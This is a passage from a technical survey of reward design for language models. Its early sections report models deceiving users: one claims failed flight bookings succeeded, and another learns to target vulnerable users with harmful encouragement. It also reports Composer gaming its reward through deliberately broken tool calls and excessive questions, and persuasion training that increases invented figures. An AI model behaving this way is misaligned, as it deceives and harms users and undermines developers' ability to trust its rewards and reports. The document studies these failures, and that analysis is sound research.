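El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what else changes when a model learns to win over an audience. (The title refers to a 2014 essay in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They set three tasks, each with 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote a sales pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description, a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post about a news article. In every task, they instructed the model to stay faithful to the source and to be persuasive. For example, they told it to write a post that would get as many likes as possible.

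The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two versions of a text, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the versions.

El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to reproduce both. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought. With $a$ for the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two versions, $m_y$ for the winner and $t_i$ for the thoughts of character $i$, training minimises the average of

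$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

El and Zou set $\lambda$ to 1. Setting it to 0 gives rejection fine-tuning.

They then compared each trained model head to head with its original version and used GPT-4o to check the texts for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of the comparisons. "False content" is misrepresentation in the sales task and invented figures in the other two. The last column covers populist language in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media task.

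| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content, before and after | Other harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

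Nine of the ten harm rates rose. In one case, an article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a pitch for a watch case described it as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The abstract presents these results as percentages, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Qwen's misrepresentation in the sales task rose by 39.6 per cent, but that is a change from about 9 to about 13 out of 1,024 pitches. The clearest result is the rise in invented figures in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, which is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the other changes, taken individually, could be due to chance. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and report how much the results varied, but this measures only the judge's consistency, not how much the results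 would vary between training runs.

The abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, and the deceptive marketing figure comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures also come from different runs, but the social media figures come from a single run.

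Success did not always trade off against honesty. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half while its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer invented figures. The experiment supports the conclusion that an audience's approval gives no protection against false content, even when the instructions demand accuracy. This is worrying given how gentle the training was. Choosing the better of two texts corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.19, though fine-tuning on the winners can move a model further.

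"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o looked for, which was any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. An invented death toll counts, but a false statement without a number does not. The results of a human check of 20 texts per category mostly matched GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o had missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

### What a simulated audience leaves out

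The characters in El and Zou's audience came from a dataset of biographies, including one of Dorothy from Kansas, who loves her dog Toto. More importantly, the characters saw only the two competing texts. They had no product description or news article to check them against, so an invented detail could only help. A real customer who orders a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrication.

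When the team described the audience with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, town or country) instead of biographies, the trained models won by more on average, but the harms changed. Populist language still rose by 19 per cent on average, and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. The rate of invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 per cent. On social media, Qwen with text feedback again invented many more figures, while the other three combinations of model and method invented fewer.

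One test had 38 real people choose between a pitch from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, across 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The significance calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but the same people answered many questions about the same few products, so the evidence is weaker than the reported odds of about 1 in 6,000 suggest. Like the simulated audience, the participants saw only the pitches. The test supports the claim that persuasion learned from a simulated audience works on people, but it did not examine whether training on real buyers would have led to the same false claims.

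Simulators of user engagement are improving. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains one on large logs of user behaviour. Its F1 score, averaged over the kinds of reaction it predicts, is 7.2 points higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter model it started from, and its predictions keep improving as the history for each user grows from 10 to 150 items. This brings simulated engagement closer to real engagement but does not make engagement a better measure of quality. A policy that trains against a more accurate simulator will get better at exploiting real people's weaknesses as well as at appealing to their good judgement.

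### When users reward what harms them

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users whose approval is a bad guide from the start. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the answers, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

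In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the error tended to get poor ratings, and training taught the model to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In a second setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to take drugs or steal, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The model had gone through safety training and almost never encouraged them at first, but it learned to within a few rounds.

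Most people would not reward such encouragement, so the team also tried a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. This can happen because the model's output depends on the whole conversation, so training can change its behaviour towards some users but not others. The change is also very hard to see in an average rating. If the harmful answers raise those users' ratings by half a point, the average for all users rises by a hundredth of a point.

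The experiment made this easier than it would be in real life, because another model had written a background for each vulnerable user that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Real people give subtler signs. In one setting, which the team calls unrealistic, users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The booking case needs no such assumptions. Anyone can believe a confirmation for a flight that doesn't exist, and users give the thumbs-up long before they get to the airport and find out. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the trained models often did no worse than before.

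### Cursor and the claim that users expose cheating

Cursor makes a program for writing software, with a built-in model called Composer that edits the user's code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the company trains Composer on users' responses. In about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it.

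In a live comparison, edits by a new version of Composer stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. A kept edit is probably the best usage signal in this section, because programmers run their code. But the company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the new version was also 10.3 per cent faster. Chai's users talked less when replies came a second later, so some of Composer's gain may have come from speed. Both measures are close to what the training rewards, so they should improve even if the code does not.

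Composer learned two ways around the reward. At first, Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. This can happen even if broken calls are never rewarded. If the model attempts a hard task properly 95 per cent of the time and breaks the call the other 5 per cent, and most of the proper attempts fail, training makes proper attempts less probable. Broken calls then become more common, even though training ignores them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures.

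Composer also learned to avoid penalties in a way that looked more reasonable, by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor does not publish its reward, but if, for illustration, a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, then asking is the better choice whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50 per cent, and the model has no incentive to finish the job later. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40 per cent. The share of Composer's replies that contained edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

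Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so the company sees each attempt at cheating as a kind of bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model by definition.

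That last step is true, but it doesn't settle whether the reward captures what users want, which is the question at issue. The two cases also don't fit the argument well. Users who got a broken tool call may have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. With the clarifying questions, staff found the problem by monitoring edit rates. That data came from real users, which is a point in Cursor's favour, but finding the problem still depended on staff watching the right metric.

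Meta's experiment is even harder to reconcile with the argument. Real users gave 28 per cent more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. Whatever they thought of the goodbyes, their reactions raised the model's score instead of revealing the problem.

Users can expose cheating when they notice the failure soon and can respond in a way that the reward includes. A program that crashes on its first run meets these conditions, so Cursor's argument is good for such faults. It is much weaker for an edit that works but leaves a security hole. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, when the hole is still in the code, so the edit counts as one that the user kept.

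## Rewarding closeness to a reference text

A developer who doesn't want to depend on users' reactions can compare each answer with a text already written by an expert or a stronger model. The comparison is quick and takes little compute. But it mostly compares wording, and the correct answer to most questions can be worded in many ways.

Suppose the reference answer to a medical question is "The drug does not lower blood pressure". One of the model's answers, "The drug does lower blood pressure", is false. Another, "Blood pressure is unchanged by this medicine", is correct. ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, compares single words. All six words of the false answer appear in the seven-word reference, so its precision is 1, its recall is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92. The correct answer shares only "blood" and "pressure" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.29.

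If the model writes the false sentence twice and the correct one three times, GRPO reinforces the false sentence exactly as strongly as it reinforced the two Vienna answers in the earlier example.

### Ways to score closeness

ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, combines runs of one, two, three and four words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

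$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the precision for runs of $n$ words, and $w_n$ is its weight, usually a quarter. A repeated run counts as a match only as many times as it appears in a reference, so writing "blood" ten times doesn't help. The factor BP lowers the score when the answer's length $c$ is below the reference's length $r$. BLEU has no recall term, so without this factor a model could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match. If no run of four words matches, $p_4$ and the score are both zero. Programs usually prevent this by smoothing, for instance by adding 1 to both the number of matches and the number of runs.

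Edit similarity counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. The table shows these measures for the two answers, ignoring capitalization.

| Measure | "The drug does lower blood pressure" (false) | "Blood pressure is unchanged by this medicine" (right) |
|---|---|---|
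| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Edit similarity, by word | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Comparing longer runs of words narrows the gap a little, because the missing "not" breaks several of them, but none of the measures ranks the right answer first.

Edit similarity is an attractive reward for program repair because past corrections by human programmers supply plenty of references. Suppose the human's correction is `if age >= 18:`. The faulty line `if age > 18:` scores 0.92 because it differs by only one character, even though it excludes everyone who is exactly 18. The line `if not age < 18:` does the same as the correction but scores 0.63. Running both lines with an age of 18 would show which one is correct, so edit similarity makes most sense for code that developers can't practically run.

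Embedding similarity can match words that are spelled differently. BERTScore, the best-known version, turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and compares these lists. It can then count "medicine" as a close match for "drug", which raises the right answer's score. The false answer probably still scores well, because each of its words also appears in the reference.

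### The probability of the reference answer

A developer can also use a reference answer without scoring the wording of the model's own answer. The model writes its reasoning, the program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer given the reasoning.

Suppose that after sound reasoning the policy gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other six words of the reference 0.8. After unsound reasoning it gives "not" only 0.1. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these numbers, which is 0.24 after sound reasoning and 0.03 after unsound reasoning, so the sound reasoning gets a clearly higher reward. A policy that favours "medicine" over "drug" gets a lower reward in both cases, but this hardly matters under GRPO, which only compares the attempts with each other.

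For an answer with one accepted wording, this reward is a less noisy form of an exact-match check. If the policy would give the reference answer, "Vienna", in 70 per cent of draws after a certain piece of reasoning, exact match gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the draw, with an average of 0.7, while the probability-based reward is 0.7 every time.

The method gets worse as references get longer. If each of a hundred words has a probability of 0.8, the product is about two in ten billion. Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them avoids such tiny numbers, but it reduces the influence of the words that matter. In the blood-pressure example, the average falls only from 0.81 after sound reasoning to 0.70 after unsound reasoning, because "not" is one word of seven. In a hundred-word reference, chance differences in the other 99 words could easily outweigh it.

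*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar objection to ordinary supervised training, which also raises the probability of human-written text. It points out that such training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym.

### Summaries trained for ROUGE

The blood-pressure sentences are invented, but researchers saw something similar in real training long before today's chatbots. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary. They compared three kinds of training. Supervised training taught the model to predict the reference summary word by word. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for the ROUGE-L score of the summaries it wrote itself. The mixed version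 minimised a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. Because $\gamma$ also has to make up for the different sizes of the two losses, this value doesn't mean that the supervised loss hardly counted.

Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written which.

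| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores had by far the lowest ratings. Its summaries tended to end in sentence fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, contains "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's more readable summary of the same article scored about 42. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a fragment can raise the score even if it isn't part of a complete sentence.

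Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

The paper's abstract is a little misleading because it reports results from two different models together. The ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 came from the model that readers liked least, while the higher quality found in human evaluation was that of the mixed model.

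The mixed training repaired the grammar, which supports using supervised training alongside a closeness reward. It helped less with factual accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article scored 44 and reads fairly smoothly, but it describes Button as someone's team-mate for 11 races, a claim that is not in the article.

Three years later, Stiennon's team at OpenAI tested ROUGE on summaries of Reddit posts. They used it to select summaries by best-of-n sampling, not to train a model, and asked people to compare the chosen summaries with the human-written references. Under ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a substantially lower level than under a reward model trained on human choices. Further selection on the reward model eventually made summaries worse too, so the two signals differ in degree.

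The paper's other finding about ROUGE matters more for training. When two summaries came from supervised models, ROUGE picked the one people preferred about 57 per cent of the time. When both came from models trained on human feedback, it did so about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models were still right 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE could therefore be used to tell a bad summary from a decent one, but not to choose between two good ones.

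People may have overlooked this partly because they used ROUGE to compare whole systems. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that ROUGE agrees well with human judgement when scores are averaged over all of a system's output, but on 2,500 individual summaries it could hardly identify the ones people liked. Averaging over thousands of texts cancels much of the noise from wording. That doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where the reward has to identify the best of, say, five answers to the same question.

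The references can also be mediocre. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the two news sources on which the 2017 models trained, Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. On the Reddit posts, labellers gave 23 per cent of the reference summaries the top mark of 7, compared with 45 per cent of the summaries from the largest model trained on human feedback. A reward for closeness would have penalised that model for departing from the references, even though its summaries received the top mark more often.

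### Critiques and emotion words

Newer systems often use a language model or a table of synonyms to compare meanings instead of words. This would give credit to "Blood pressure is unchanged by this medicine", but it does not prevent padding.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right answer, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for one smaller judge. The team therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. A second language model extracted the points from the judge's critique and the human's and matched them.

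They first measured the match by recall. The judge learned to write too many critiques, much as the chemistry model had learned to make calls. The judge's benchmark results fell even as its reward rose.

Recall had looked good beforehand. The team had checked 49 critiques by hand and tested which automatic score agreed best with their verdicts. A recall score agreed most often, on 46 of the 49. But those critiques came from models not yet trained to maximise recall, so few of them would have been padded.

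The team switched to F1 and counted only the main points, leaving out nitpicks. An F1 above 0.5 earned a bonus only if the judge had also named the right answer. This worked for a while, but in long training runs the judge began to repeat the same critique. Its responses became very long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly, and it named the right answer less often.

F1 should discourage padding, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't. A likely reason is that the matching program counted every copy of a correct point as another correct point. Suppose the human critic made two points, and the judge makes one of them plus three wrong ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the judge writes its correct point four times, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, which is enough for the bonus. BLEU's rule about repeated runs is meant to prevent this kind of overcounting.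 Wang and colleagues solved the problem by telling the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

With that repair, the reward modestly improved the judge's accuracy on all seven test sets. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent when trained the same way without the reward for critiques. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8, but its seven separate scores average 63.4.)

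*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports padding in a much simpler output. The model watches a short video and lists the emotions of the person in it, using an open vocabulary. The reward compares the list with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions, so that "joyful" can match "happy". Adding a synonym does not change the score, but adding a new kind of emotion gives the list another chance to match a label. The model began to produce long lists full of redundant words.

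The team multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model's list was longer than the human one. With $y$ for the number of human labels and $o$ for the number of words in the model's list, they tried three versions:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{o-y+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{y}{o}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log y}{\log o}$$

If the human list has three words and the model's has six, the reward shrinks to 25 per cent under $P_1$, 50 per cent under $P_2$ and 61 per cent under $P_3$. All three penalties ended the long lists, though with $P_1$, the strictest, the reward deteriorated during training. The team describes $P_3$ as the mildest, but it isn't when the human list has a single word. Because the logarithm of 1 is 0, a model that answers "happy, surprised" where the label is "happy" gets no reward under $P_3$ and half the reward under the other two.

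The model without any penalty still scored highest on the benchmark, at 68.39, while the others scored between 67.60 and 68.05. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have chosen that model despite its padded lists, because the benchmark uses the same measure as the reward.

Lian and colleagues also provide evidence in favour of such rewards. This kind of model scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning. Supervised training on another 1,000 labelled videos raised the score only to 62.84, while reinforcement learning on the same videos raised it to about 68, even with a length penalty. Some of the gain must come from training on the measure used for testing. Scores fell slightly on a simpler task, judging whether a person's mood was positive or negative. The team attributes this partly to the model using subtle emotion words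 where one plain word would do.

### Overlap as an anchor in translation

So far overlap has been the thing that went wrong. In Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, it was part of the remedy.

A team mostly at the Chinese video platform Bilibili wanted to translate colloquial subtitles from Chinese into English. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of a weaker model with 7 billion parameters, and it was 99.5 per cent accurate. They then trained the weaker model on that reward. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose and then fell, and the model started adding sentences that were not in the original. The reward model's only examples of bad translations were of the kind the weaker model wrote before this training.

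Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model in rounds, each time on the policy's latest translations. For formal texts, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU and added the prediction to the reward. They preferred predicted BLEU to the real score because reference translations contain errors and give only one possible wording. The table shows results for English to Chinese. COMETKiwi is a separate model that rates translations without a reference.

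| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| Learned reward, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Learned reward, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| Learned reward and predicted BLEU, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without BLEU in the reward, overlap with the references fell from round to round while COMETKiwi scores rose. If COMETKiwi's scores are accurate, the translations improved as they moved away from the reference wording, and a pure BLEU reward would have discouraged that improvement. Adding BLEU to the learned reward gave the best result on both measures. Since the model trained on BLEU, its rise was expected, and the evidence for better translation is the much smaller rise in COMETKiwi.

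On English to German, which was not part of the training, the COMETKiwi score fell from 71.53 to 69.81 with the learned reward alone and to 68.74 with BLEU added. Supervised training lowered it the most, to 67.88.

### The case for BLEU as a reward

No program can check a cover letter or a travel plan, so developers usually score such texts with a reward model. Chang's team tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model at lower cost, and it worked better than past results would suggest.

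The test used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. Each answer got a BLEU score for its similarity to texts written by other language models, and the higher-scoring answer was taken as the winner. With five such reference texts, this method agreed with the human vote 74.2 per cent of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7 per cent of the time, and one with 27 billion agreed 75.6 or 77.6 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The baseline of always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1 per cent of the time.

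The quality of the reference mattered more than the number of references. A single text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72 per cent agreement. A single text by a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9 per cent, which is worse than choosing by length. References by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5 per cent, and they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with. In a very long reference, most runs of words match neither answer, which probably reduces the influence of the few that distinguish the two.

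The team then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, choosing those where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. For comparison, they also trained with the smaller reward model and with ordinary supervised learning on the same references. The table gives average scores on four sets of test prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
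|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model, fell further behind on the smaller one, and was slightly ahead on the Llama model, which had already had some supervised training before the comparison began. Random rewards had little effect or did harm, so the gains cannot come from reinforcement learning alone.

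For a developer who already has references, the most relevant comparison is with supervised training, since imitating the references directly is simpler. Using BLEU as the reward beat supervised training by 4.6 points on the larger Qwen model and by 1.6 on the smaller, but was 1.0 point worse on Llama. Chang and colleagues caution that the two methods are hard to compare fairly.

Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. Both were authors of the paper, but they had not seen the answers before or set up the comparison. One rated the BLEU version at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5 per cent of cases, the other in 52.5 per cent. The paper concludes that people found the two equally good. That is a generous reading, because these figures count ties in BLEU's favour and the second person strictly preferred the reward-model version in 47.5 per cent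 of cases.

In a separate automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU version was more accurate on two of three sets of questions and equally accurate on the third. A typical answer in these tests contains many names, dates and numbers, and an answer that gets them right will share them with a good reference. Overlap can therefore reward accuracy on average, even though it can miss a single word that reverses a sentence's meaning, as in the blood-pressure example.

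BLEU worked here, although ROUGE had ruined the summaries of 2017. Chang's team attributes the difference to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting model probably matters most, because a model that already writes fluent prose rarely produces a string of fragments, so training has few fragments to reinforce. The training was also short, a single pass through 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after ten times as much.

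### When closeness is good enough

Rewarding closeness to a reference text works best when the answer is short and has only one or two correct forms. Rewards based on exact match or F1 trained good search agents, as in *R1-Searcher*, because the reference answers were names, dates and places. The probability the model assigns to the reference answer is also most reliable as a reward for answers like these.

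BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematical prompts, probably because a right answer can take forms that have little text in common, such as $x = 1/2$ and $2x = 1$. A program that compares values is better for such questions. BLEU agreed well with the reward models on writing tasks, where one might expect the most trouble, so the number of possible wordings cannot be the whole explanation. A long piece of writing has more chances to match the reference than a formula does.

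For longer answers, a developer needs references that are better than what the model already writes and about as long as the answers should be. Several references are better than one. The reward has to count precision as well as recall, and it should give no credit for repetition. Stopping training early or keeping some supervised training also helps.

Adding references can raise the scores of correct answers with unusual wording, but it doesn't lower the score of a false answer that resembles one of the references. Suppose the developer adds a second reference to the medical question, "Blood pressure is unchanged by this drug", and scores each answer against whichever reference is closer. The right answer now shares six of its seven words with a reference, and its F1 rises from 0.29 to 0.86, but the false answer still scores 0.92. To lower that score, the developer needs a separate check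 of the fact, here whether the answer claims that the drug works, and should give credit for overlap only to answers that pass it.

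## Rewarding familiar text without intending to

A developer can reward familiar wording unintentionally, even without using reference texts in the reward. When two answers are equally good, raters more often choose the one that reads like text they have met before. A reward model trained on their choices learns this preference, which is called typicality bias.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, gave the bias its name and measured it. They expected to find it because psychologists have long known that people come to like what they see often, and that they take easily read text to be truer and better. Their main data came from HelpSteer, a collection in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The team formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, they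 took the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, under a base model, meaning a language model that has only learned to predict text. They then fitted

$$P(\text{answer 1 is rated more helpful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_1-\ell_2)}}$$

If familiarity made no difference, $\alpha$ would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, an answer whose $\ell$ is higher by 0.5, meaning its tokens are on average about 1.6 times as probable, has a 57 per cent chance of winning.

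The team also used five base models to check 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one collection. Even in the HelpSteer pairs, equally correct answers can differ in clarity. A base model will probably assign a lower probability to a muddled answer than to a clear one, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect a sensible preference for clear writing.

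### How a mild preference narrows the policy

Write $q$ for the quality of an answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for its probability under the reference model. A reward model that has picked up typicality bias then gives the reward $q + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average of

$$q + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}} - \beta\,(\log \pi - \log p_{\text{ref}})$$

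over the policy's own answers. Collecting the terms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{q}{\beta} + \Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\log p_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi$$

Apart from a constant, the average of this expression is minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{q/\beta}$. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

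$$\pi^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 4, training raises both to the fifth power, which gives 0.078 and 0.010, or 0.88 and 0.12 after normalising. The effect is stronger with more answers. If the reference model produces one joke 19 per cent of the time and nine equally funny jokes 9 per cent of the time each, the best policy produces the first joke 82 per cent of the time.

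The measured $\alpha$ has to be rescaled before it can be used in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it for the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is then only 1.06, a slight sharpening. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the value Jayadas and colleagues used for their search agent, the exponent is 6.7. But such a small $\beta$ also magnifies every difference in quality, so familiarity would affect the choice only between answers of almost equal quality.

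### Why the KL penalty does not bring variety back

Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to preserve variety, and it does stop the policy from putting all its probability on the highest-reward answer. But the penalty also contains the term $\beta \log p_{\text{ref}}$, which has the same form as the raters' bias. Both favour answers to which the reference model assigns high probability.

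A stronger penalty weakens the bias relative to everything else. The table shows the effect on the two answers above, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.4. The last column gives how much higher the rarer answer's quality must be for the policy to write both equally often, which is $(\alpha+\beta)\log 1.5$.

| $\beta$ | Share of the commoner answer, equal quality | Quality lead the rarer answer needs |
|---|---|---|
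| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Raising $\beta$ moves the shares back towards 0.6 and 0.4 but never past them. It also makes it harder for a better but rarer answer to overtake a more common one.

Even a reward without any bias does not solve this, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They want a model's answers to reflect how people's preferences are spread. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee and the reward model has learned this exactly, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times in ten. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy suggests coffee with probability

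$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.86$$

If the reference model never suggests tea, the policy never will either, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse. In their tests on two models, the reference model's relative preference between two sampled responses was very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect length is partly responsible, because longer texts have much lower probabilities. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance does not solve the problem.

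The two papers explain different parts of the same exponent, $1+\alpha/\beta$. The 1, which Xiao and colleagues object to, comes from the penalty. The $\alpha/\beta$ comes from the raters and is what makes the policy narrower than the reference model.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi$, which rewards the policy for spreading its answers out. The best policy is then proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, and no longer depends directly on the reference model. But if the reward includes typicality bias, $e^r$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}\,e^{q}$, so the policy still favours familiar text because the raters did.

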